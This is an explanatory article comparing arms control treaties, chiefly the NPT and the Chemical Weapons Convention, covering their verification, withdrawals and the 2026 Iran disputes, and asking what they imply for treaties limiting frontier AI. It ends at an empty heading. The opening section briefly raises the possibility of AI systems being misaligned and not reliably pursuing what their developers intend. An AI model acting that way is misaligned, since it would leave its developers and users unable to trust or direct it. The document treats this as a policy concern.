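# Arms treaties on technologies that stayed under human control, and what they imply for AI rules

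## What does it mean for a treaty to restrict a technology that people control?

An arms control treaty is a written agreement in which states accept limits on the weapons they may develop, test, own, deploy or use. Governments have made such agreements since the Hague Conventions of 1899. Some cap the arsenals of two rivals, while others set rules for a whole kind of weapon or for a place where states might put weapons. Five treaties of the second type come up often in debates about artificial intelligence: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Outer Space Treaty, the Seabed Treaty and the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. All five remain in force and legally bind the states that ratify them.

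Researchers and campaigners have proposed international limits on the most advanced AI systems. Many of them argue that these systems might be misaligned, meaning that they don't reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such an agreement might end, cites a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues that would lift the limits only once there is an "established consensus" on methods for aligning superintelligent AI. On that reasoning, anyone who expects AI systems to stay obedient has little reason to want a treaty.

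The five weapons treaties do not fit this reasoning. Diplomats in 1968 did not fear that a nuclear warhead would choose its own target, and nerve agents have no aims. States still accepted binding limits on both, and many let international inspectors into their industrial plants to show that they were complying.

### Three fears about an obedient technology

A controllable technology does what its operator directs, so the danger lies in the operator's choices. It can still cause accidents. Wind can carry gas back over the troops who released it, and the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Is Arms Control?*, notes that critics of nuclear deterrence worry about error and the physical loss of weapons or material. These are accidents in handling weapons that have no goals of their own.

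States have had three main reasons to restrict technologies that people control. One is the fear of deliberate misuse, including cruelty in war. For example, Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Legal Tools Database, 1995) forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind corrective lenses. The negotiators had in mind lasers that worked as intended.

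The stability concern is that a technology will set off an arms race or give rivals a reason to strike first. In March 1969 President Nixon told the American delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks to seek a ban on weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor. His reason, quoted in Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, was that such an agreement would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start." The danger comes from how each side responds to the other, and it can arise even if neither intends to fire.

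The sovereignty concern is that some states will take territory, resources or decisions away from others. In 1967 only the United States and the Soviet Union had any prospect of landing people on the Moon, and the Outer Space Treaty barred them and everyone else from claiming it.

Most treaties address more than one of these fears. Governments also join for reasons unrelated to fear of the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations lists saving money and escaping sanctions among the motives for arms control. A government can therefore sign a treaty without sharing the concern that produced it.

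The same fears already appear in discussions of AI. Finke lists failures of mutual deterrence, engineered pandemics and unemployment alongside the danger from autonomous systems, and warns that signatories may agree on a limit for different reasons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from both intentional misuse and unintentional misalignment at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain.

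### How a treaty comes to bind

Agreement on a text binds nobody. Once negotiators have adopted it, states sign, and where the treaty requires ratification a signature only authenticates the text and shows willingness to continue. It does carry one duty. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.)

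A state that signs a treaty consents to be bound by it when it ratifies. In a treaty among many states, each one ratifies by depositing a formal document with the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's records. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, and it can be very long. Brazil signed the Seabed Treaty in September 1971 and ratified it in May 1988, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Verdragenbank, *Treaty on the Prohibition of the Emplacement of Nuclear Weapons*). Bolivia signed on the day the treaty opened for signature and has never ratified it. A state that did not sign can join in a single step, called accession, as China did in 1991.

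Even then the treaty has no force until enough states have ratified it, and it binds only those that have consented. Negotiators choose the threshold carefully. The Outer Space Treaty needed only five ratifications, but according to the online encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty*, these had to include the three depositary governments (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain), so neither superpower was bound before the other. The same was true of the Seabed Treaty, which the Dutch register shows all three ratifying on 18 May 1972, the day it took effect.

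A treaty can also fail because states fear being bound alone. A 1925 convention to supervise the international arms trade required 14 ratifications. Sixteen states deposited ratifications, but many were conditional on other states ratifying, and the convention never entered into force, according to *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

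Verification means gathering evidence on whether parties keep their promises. Under the NPT, the IAEA uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. States may also accept an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more access to information and sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The chemical treaty has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which conducts routine inspections and investigates alleged violations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. As a result, according to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program, which defectors revealed.

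The IAEA can detect a breach but cannot punish it. Its inspectors report to a 35-member Board of Governors, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. Only the council can impose sanctions or authorize force. The five countries that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers are also the council's permanent members, and each has a veto, so this process is of little use against them or against a state that one of them protects. The OPCW's members can suspend some of an offender's rights within the organization, as they did with Syria. Beyond that, enforcement depends on what other governments are willing to do.

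A party can also leave a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty allows withdrawal on one year's notice. The NPT requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that have jeopardized the country's supreme interests. Three months is short by treaty standards. Finke cites an analysis of 86 international agreements in which even a four-month notice period would rank at only the 28th percentile. If a treaty has no exit clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

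Finke also searched the texts of earlier arms and environmental agreements for a condition under which the whole treaty would lapse because its goal had been met, and found none. The agreements' exit provisions mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the goal is met.

Several states have recently left arms treaties. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first time a state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI (2026). By February 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left the ban on anti-personnel mines, citing the security situation created by Russia's war in Ukraine. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, the Russian newspaper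 Parlamentskaya Gazeta, in *Fars* (2026), reported that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee had said members would quickly pass an exit law once the country's leaders decided on it.

### The five treaties side by side

| Treaty | Opened (in force) | What parties may not do | Main concern | Verification | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 (1967) | Station weapons of mass destruction in space; build military bases on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or claim them | Sovereignty and stability | Visits to installations on celestial bodies; no inspection in orbit | 116 |
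| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 (1970) | Five recognized nuclear powers: hand on nuclear weapons. All others: acquire them | Stability | IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons | 191 |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 (1972) | Place weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | Stability | Observation, then consultation and agreed inspection | 90 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 (1997) | Develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons | Misuse | Declarations and OPCW inspections | 193 |
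| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1995 (1998) | Use or transfer lasers designed to blind permanently | Misuse | None | 111 |

The laser protocol belongs to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that states extend by adding separate protocols. The protocol had 111 parties as of March 2025, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The chemical total is from SIPRI, as of December 2025.

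Some of the other totals depend on the source or on how parties are counted. UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), the official UN record, lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty at the start of 2025, while the encyclopedia article gives 118. The Seabed Treaty figure is the number of present-day states with a ratification, accession or succession in the Dutch register. For the NPT, the Council on Foreign Relations gives 191, but the total depends partly on whether a list still includes North Korea, whose withdrawal the United Nations does not recognize as legitimate.

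Choosing one main concern for each treaty also takes some judgment. The NPT, for instance, lets five states keep nuclear weapons but prohibits the large majority from having them, which also raises a question about sovereignty.

The treaties differ far more in how they verify compliance than in how many states have joined. The two with standing inspectorates cover materials that civilian industry handles every day, so a government could hide weapons work inside an ordinary reactor or chemical plant. Under the seabed treaty, parties mostly watch one another. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library summarizes the procedure as observation, then consultation and inspection if doubts arise, and finally referral to the Security Council. More than a hundred states have joined the laser protocol even though it has no verification procedure.

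### What people use the precedents to argue

Supporters of AI rules cite treaties like these for three claims: that states can agree to binding limits on a technology they control, that such limits work, and that similar limits would work for AI. They often make these claims together, but the claims need very different amounts of evidence.

Existing treaties show that governments can agree to restrict a powerful tool even when they don't fear the tool itself. They may not accept every proposed restriction, though, and the governments that made these treaties were careful about what they left out. The five recognized nuclear powers kept their arsenals, and the laser protocol bans use and transfer but not manufacture. The Outer Space Treaty still permits states to send weapons through space, as LegaCarta's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* observes, so it left long-range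 missiles unrestricted.

Judging whether the treaties work requires knowing what states would have done without them, which membership lists do not show. The Hague Conventions banned chemical warfare, but armies used gas widely in the First World War. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later established that its forces had used chemical weapons several times from 2014 onward. Success is harder to document than breaches like these, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace and because states tend to join treaties they would have obeyed anyway (a selection effect). The convention's total of 193 parties is therefore good evidence that governments accept the rule in public, but weak evidence that it changed their behavior.

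The claim about AI also requires showing that AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever respects made restraint hold. Wasil and colleagues consider agreements on dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military uses, especially relevant because AI has both. AI does share this trait, but so do nuclear material, which inspectors can measure and account for, and pathogens, for which no treaty inspectorate exists. The trait does not establish whether outsiders could detect a forbidden AI project, or how much a country would gain by running one. A treaty can also succeed for reasons that do not apply to AI. If the laser protocol has held because armies saw little military value in blinding people, it is a poor guide to restricting a technology that armies want very much.

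## Why did states agree to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and did it work?

The first plan to control nuclear weapons by international agreement was far more ambitious than the NPT, and it failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to a new UN commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

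The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the reverse order, with a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing stocks before any controls. He also refused to give up the veto. Baruch's sequence would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans kept their monopoly. Soviet scientists were already building a bomb, and under Gromyko's plan the Americans would have disarmed with no reliable way of knowing that. The commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because of Soviet opposition.

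Better drafting would probably not have saved it. Carl Robichaud argues in the magazine Asterisk that it failed partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a shared danger. Gromyko wrote four decades later that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb project. A 1949 American intelligence report predicted a Soviet weapon by mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one a few months after the report circulated.

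### A smaller request

Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and civilian reactors were making it feasible for many more governments to build one. The United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries through its Atoms for Peace program to gain influence. According to Asterisk, about a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons from the 1950s on, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the earliest. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to.

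Ireland found a way around the deadlock of 1946. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had argued since 1958 that the UN should deal with the spread of nuclear weapons separately from existing arsenals. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons or the information for making them, and other states would not make or acquire nuclear weapons. The resolution left the American and Soviet stockpiles alone and required neither international ownership of the world's uranium mines nor a change to the veto.

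In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. A month earlier, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study listing eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected that many more could follow soon afterward, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

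The United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to take up the Irish idea. Each new nuclear power was another government that could start a nuclear war or draw a superpower into one, and an ally with its own bomb would be harder to lead. The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. The main obstacle to a treaty was an American proposal for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, including West Germany. Serious talks began in Geneva in 1965 but made little progress until the United States let the proposal lapse. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts. A warhead under West German command would have worked exactly like an American one, so the superpowers' objection was to the number of governments that could order a nuclear strike.

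### What each side gave

The resulting treaty, the NPT, divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The first group is limited to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so it consists of the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, and no country can join it by testing a device later.

Article I forbids these five to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear state make or acquire them. The superpowers gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted to do these things. The United States kept warheads on the territory of NATO allies and maintained that this was lawful because American forces controlled them. The arrangement is still contentious. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that several Western European governments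 had to defend it at that year's conference.

Under Article II, every other party promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also bars all parties, including the nuclear powers, from exporting nuclear material or specialized equipment for producing it to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to let inspectors into their own plants, though all five later volunteered some access.

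In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to share technology. Governments have generally read this right to cover uranium enrichment, which is a serious weakness because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run longer, bomb material. A state can therefore get close to a weapon without breaking the treaty.

In return, non-nuclear states also got Article VI, in which all parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Mexico and other non-nuclear states had pressed for this duty during the talks but could not get a deadline.

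Article X sets out the terms for leaving the treaty, and it originally gave the non-nuclear states some leverage too. The treaty was to run for 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up the threat of letting it lapse in exchange for political promises on disarmament and on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Disputes over those promises have troubled review conferences ever since.

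Many of the states that mattered most stayed out at first. France and China did not join until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also declined to join, and several of them had weapons programs. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier."

### How inspectors look for missing plutonium

Most non-nuclear parties have safeguards agreements with the IAEA based on the same model from the early 1970s. Their purpose is to detect promptly whether a state has diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material from peaceful use, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely.

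The state first gives the agency design information about its nuclear plants and a list of its nuclear material. The agency then divides the plants into areas where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. Operators keep accounts of the material and report changes. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material the inspectors have already measured.

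A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some critics consider the 8 kg figure too high because a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

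Suppose a plant starts a month with 200 kg of separated plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg. It should then hold 210 kg. If inspectors find only 202 kg, the calculation is:

(200 + 50) − (40 + 202) = 8 kg

Enough nuclear material for one bomb is missing. It may be stuck in the pipes, or the accounts may be wrong, but the agency now has to find out.

The difficulty grows with the size of the plant, because no measurement is exact. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year. A 1 percent uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors cannot rule out a diversion there through accounting alone, so they also rely on continuous monitoring and more frequent checks.

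Timing matters as much as quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state that had prepared everything else would need about seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into the metal parts of a bomb, one to three weeks for pure plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel. If inspectors came once a year, a government could remove 8 kg of oxide the day after they left and have a bomb about eleven months before the next inspection. The agency therefore aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium within a month, and of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, which would give other governments some chance of reacting before the weapon existed. By the agency's own estimates, even a month is too slow for plutonium metal.

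All of this depends on bombs needing plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and possible to measure. It also depends on the state having told the inspectors where to look. Whether computing chips could be a similar physical bottleneck for AI is disputed.

### What Iraq had not declared

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted IAEA inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that it had run a large secret weapons program and had tried several methods of enriching uranium. Some of the work was done at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. In 1990 Iraq had also started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under safeguards.

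The inspectors had mostly been doing the job governments had given them. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the state declares its material and facilities, and the agency checks the declaration. The agency could in principle ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information to base a request on and no habit of making one. So a state could pass its inspections while building a second, undeclared nuclear program nearby.

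The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, along with research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, generally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. The agency can then look for contradictions, such as a country making centrifuge parts but declaring no enrichment plant, and ask for an explanation.

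The protocol is voluntary, and a government with something to hide has an obvious reason not to join. It is in force in about 140 states, according to Asterisk.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, declaring that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount. Environmental samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production.

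That agreement collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea withdrew again, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. Flatoff (2026), in *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, calls the withdrawal illegal for lack of proper notice. The legal dispute made no practical difference, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors had caught the discrepancy more than a decade earlier, but governments could not or would not do enough about it.

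### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. No state that the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons has openly tested one while a party in good standing.

This is far better than Kennedy feared. McNamara's list was fairly accurate by comparison. Four of his eight countries built the bomb (China, Israel, India and South Africa), although only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The larger spread he expected afterward never happened. Israel secretly built a weapon in 1967, and India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974. The CIA then listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. Since 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa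 and North Korea have built weapons.

South Africa then decided in 1989 to dismantle its six warheads, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the program in 1993, after which IAEA inspectors checked its production records for missing material. The decision owed little to the treaty. It came as the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the government was preparing to abandon apartheid. But membership gave South Africa a way to prove that it had disarmed. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined as non-nuclear states after trading away the Soviet warheads on their soil for economic and security assistance.

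Fewer countries built the bomb than forecast, but the treaty may not be the reason. Many forecasts assumed that any country able to build the bomb would want it. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. The United States and the Soviet Union influenced that choice by protecting allies that stayed non-nuclear and pressuring those that wavered. South Korea, for example, ratified the NPT in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to drop a weapons program. Statistical studies have not settled how much the treaty added to that pressure.

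Some of the treaty's effects are easier to trace. In 1974 a group of nuclear exporters used the safeguards condition in Article III to draw up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under inspection. India's nuclear test that year prompted suppliers to form a wider group with stricter guidelines. These controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, although the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan evaded them through a black market. The treaty also gave governments a specific promise to cite when they demanded sanctions against Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

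### Iran inside the treaty

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and has never left. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA's investigation found nearly two decades of concealed nuclear work. The UN then imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with six major powers, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits.

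By June 2025 Iran had accumulated about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, and most of the work needed to reach that level is already done at 60 percent. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, Iran's stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

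On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending inspectors' access until the security of the country's nuclear facilities was guaranteed. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that started on 28 February 2026.

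Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had also not accounted for its enriched uranium. The IAEA usually aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month, but by the November meeting it had not verified the uranium for about 17 months.

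Inspections had not kept Iran from accumulating near-weapons-grade uranium, as supporters of the strikes can fairly point out, but inspectors at least knew how much there was. The attacks reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, but inspectors then lost access, so other governments are less able to tell whether Iran is rebuilding. Iran shares responsibility for the lost access. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors from going back.

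Iranian legislators have responded to the attacks by proposing to leave the NPT. A bill introduced on 28 March 2026 would also repeal the law that implemented the 2015 agreement, according to Flatoff. The Guardian Council must approve any such bill. In September one member filed an urgent proposal to withdraw, but a colleague on the national security committee said higher officials had ruled it out. That colleague thought Iran should leave only once it had a weapon, according to Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026).

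By 23 November several bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty were in parliament's system. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had also raised the possibility of withdrawal if the fighting resumed, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). RT's *МИД Ирана* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry said the same day that Iran had announced no decision to leave and remained committed to its obligations. On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, hinted that Iran might change its nuclear doctrine, according to Ghanem's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026).

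Analysts who spoke to DW in August doubted that Iran would actually withdraw from the treaty. By staying in while restricting inspections, it can keep its adversaries guessing. Formal withdrawal would look like a declaration that Iran wanted a bomb, and the three-month notice period would give Israel and the United States time to attack first. Withdrawal could also complicate Russia's help with the Bushehr plant. These reasons to stay are sensible but have little to do with respect for the treaty, and they would weaken if Iran's leaders came to expect another attack anyway.

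### The 2026 review conference

The parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without a final document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to language about its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

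This time the most visible dispute was over a sentence in the draft declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never submitted the draft for adoption.

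Even if Iran and the United States had settled, the document would have committed the nuclear powers to very little. Despite their quarrels, the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The early version criticized the expansion of arsenals and mentioned a successor to New START, the expired treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. It also affirmed that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final version dropped or weakened all of this, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Supporters of the nuclear test ban treaty saved a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify it.

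Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime." That may turn out to be right, but the treaty's obligations do not depend on a final document, and no party withdrew after the failures of 2015 and 2022. The next review conference is due in 2031.

### Is the bargain unfair?

Critics have complained since the NPT began that it entrenches inequality. The treaty permanently separates five countries from all others based on who had tested a bomb by 1967. The nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, but without a deadline or the kind of inspections that non-nuclear states accepted. India cited this discrimination when it refused to sign.

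The International Court of Justice strengthened the complaint in 1996, when it advised that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. The nuclear powers reply that they have made deep cuts. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended, and the world total is now roughly 12,000. But the cuts came mainly from bilateral agreements and unilateral decisions that suited Washington and Moscow, and all five nuclear powers are now modernizing their forces. The events of May 2026 did not help their case. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told them it was wrong to assume that other states would keep their side of the treaty if the nuclear powers neglected theirs.

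More than 180 non-nuclear states stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the most valuable thing they received came from each other, not from the nuclear powers. This was assurance that their neighbors were not building nuclear weapons. Two neighbors may both prefer a region without nuclear weapons, but each may still start a program for fear that the other has one. If both promise not to and let outsiders inspect, that reason disappears, and neither has to pay for an arms race. Regional treaties work in the same way. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region.

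Argentina and Brazil, for example, both had nuclear programs outside full safeguards in the 1970s and 1980s, and each suspected the other. They opened their facilities to each other and created a joint inspection agency in 1991. Argentina didn't join the NPT until 1995, and Brazil until 1998, so the treaty confirmed a reassurance they had largely built themselves.

This defense of the bargain is persuasive for a country whose likely rivals have no nuclear weapons, but much less so for one that fears a nuclear power. Ukraine gave up the warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said in March 2026, a month into the war with the United States and Israel, that the NPT had "had no benefit for us." Iran's violations make it a poor representative of the other members, but a government that had complied with the treaty could reach the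 same conclusion in a similar position.

A state that forgoes nuclear weapons because its neighbors do may also reverse course if one of them builds a bomb. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country did not want a nuclear bomb but would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed one.

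## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention ban a weapon made from ordinary industrial chemicals?

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every party, whereas the NPT gives five nuclear powers a privileged status. Each party must destroy any chemical weapons it has and open its chemical industry to inspectors. Their task differs from that of the IAEA, which can try to account for all separated plutonium because it is rare and has few civilian uses. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are everyday products. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine and factories make plastics from phosgene, but armies used both as poison gas in the First World War.

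### Why a ban on use was not enough

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured about a million more. Governments responded in 1925 with the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits using poison gas in war but not making or storing it. The protocol has no inspectors. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, so in practice the protocol banned only first use. Italy violated it by using gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany held large stocks but did not use them against each other, partly because each expected retaliation.

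Iraq had been a party to the protocol since 1931. From 1983 it attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, and later with nerve agents. UN investigators confirmed chemical attacks from 1984 onward, but the Security Council imposed no penalty. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand people. Iraq had bought much of the equipment and many of the ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western companies, often as ordinary industrial goods. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to coordinate controls on such sales, and they still meet as the Australia Group.

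Iraq's attacks made a full ban more urgent, but a ban required the superpowers to agree on inspections. In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty allowing inspections almost anywhere at short notice, which the Soviet Union seemed certain to refuse. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted the idea, admitted that it had chemical weapons and said it had stopped making them. American officials then had to think harder about letting foreign inspectors into their own secret sites, and by 1991 they were asking for weaker inspection rules than they had first proposed.

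Chemical weapons had also become less useful to the superpowers' armed forces. Masks and suits slow trained troops down but protect them against gas, and nuclear weapons were a far stronger deterrent. In 1985 Congress ordered the US Army to destroy its aging chemical stockpile, but was also prepared to fund a new generation of nerve-agent weapons. As late as 1990, President George H. W. Bush wanted to keep 2 percent of the stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. He dropped that condition in May 1991, after the Gulf War. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, and 130 states signed it within three days of its opening in January 1993.

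### A weapon defined by its purpose

The negotiators defined a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, because a long list of forbidden chemicals would have outlawed useful products and a short one would have missed new poisons. Under this general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or ingredient for one is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity, for example as rocket fuel.

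A waterworks can therefore store tonnes of chlorine. If soldiers put the same chlorine in a bomb to gas a village, it is a chemical weapon. The quantity matters too, since a laboratory that tests gas masks could justify having a few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, but not 50 tonnes.

The rule also covers poisons the negotiators had never heard of. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020, laboratories working for the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, found a nerve agent in his blood and urine. It belonged to the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret, but this compound was not on any of the treaty's lists. It was still a chemical weapon, because poisoning someone is not a permitted purpose.

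The exception for law enforcement is the weakest part of the definition. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare, partly because troops under attack cannot tell whether a cloud is tear gas or something deadlier. The treaty covers stronger chemicals in much less detail. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid aerosol into a Moscow theater where militants held hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. Russia treated this as law enforcement. In 2021 a majority of the parties decided, over Russia's objection, that the exception does not cover aerosols of this kind.

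### Which factories have to report

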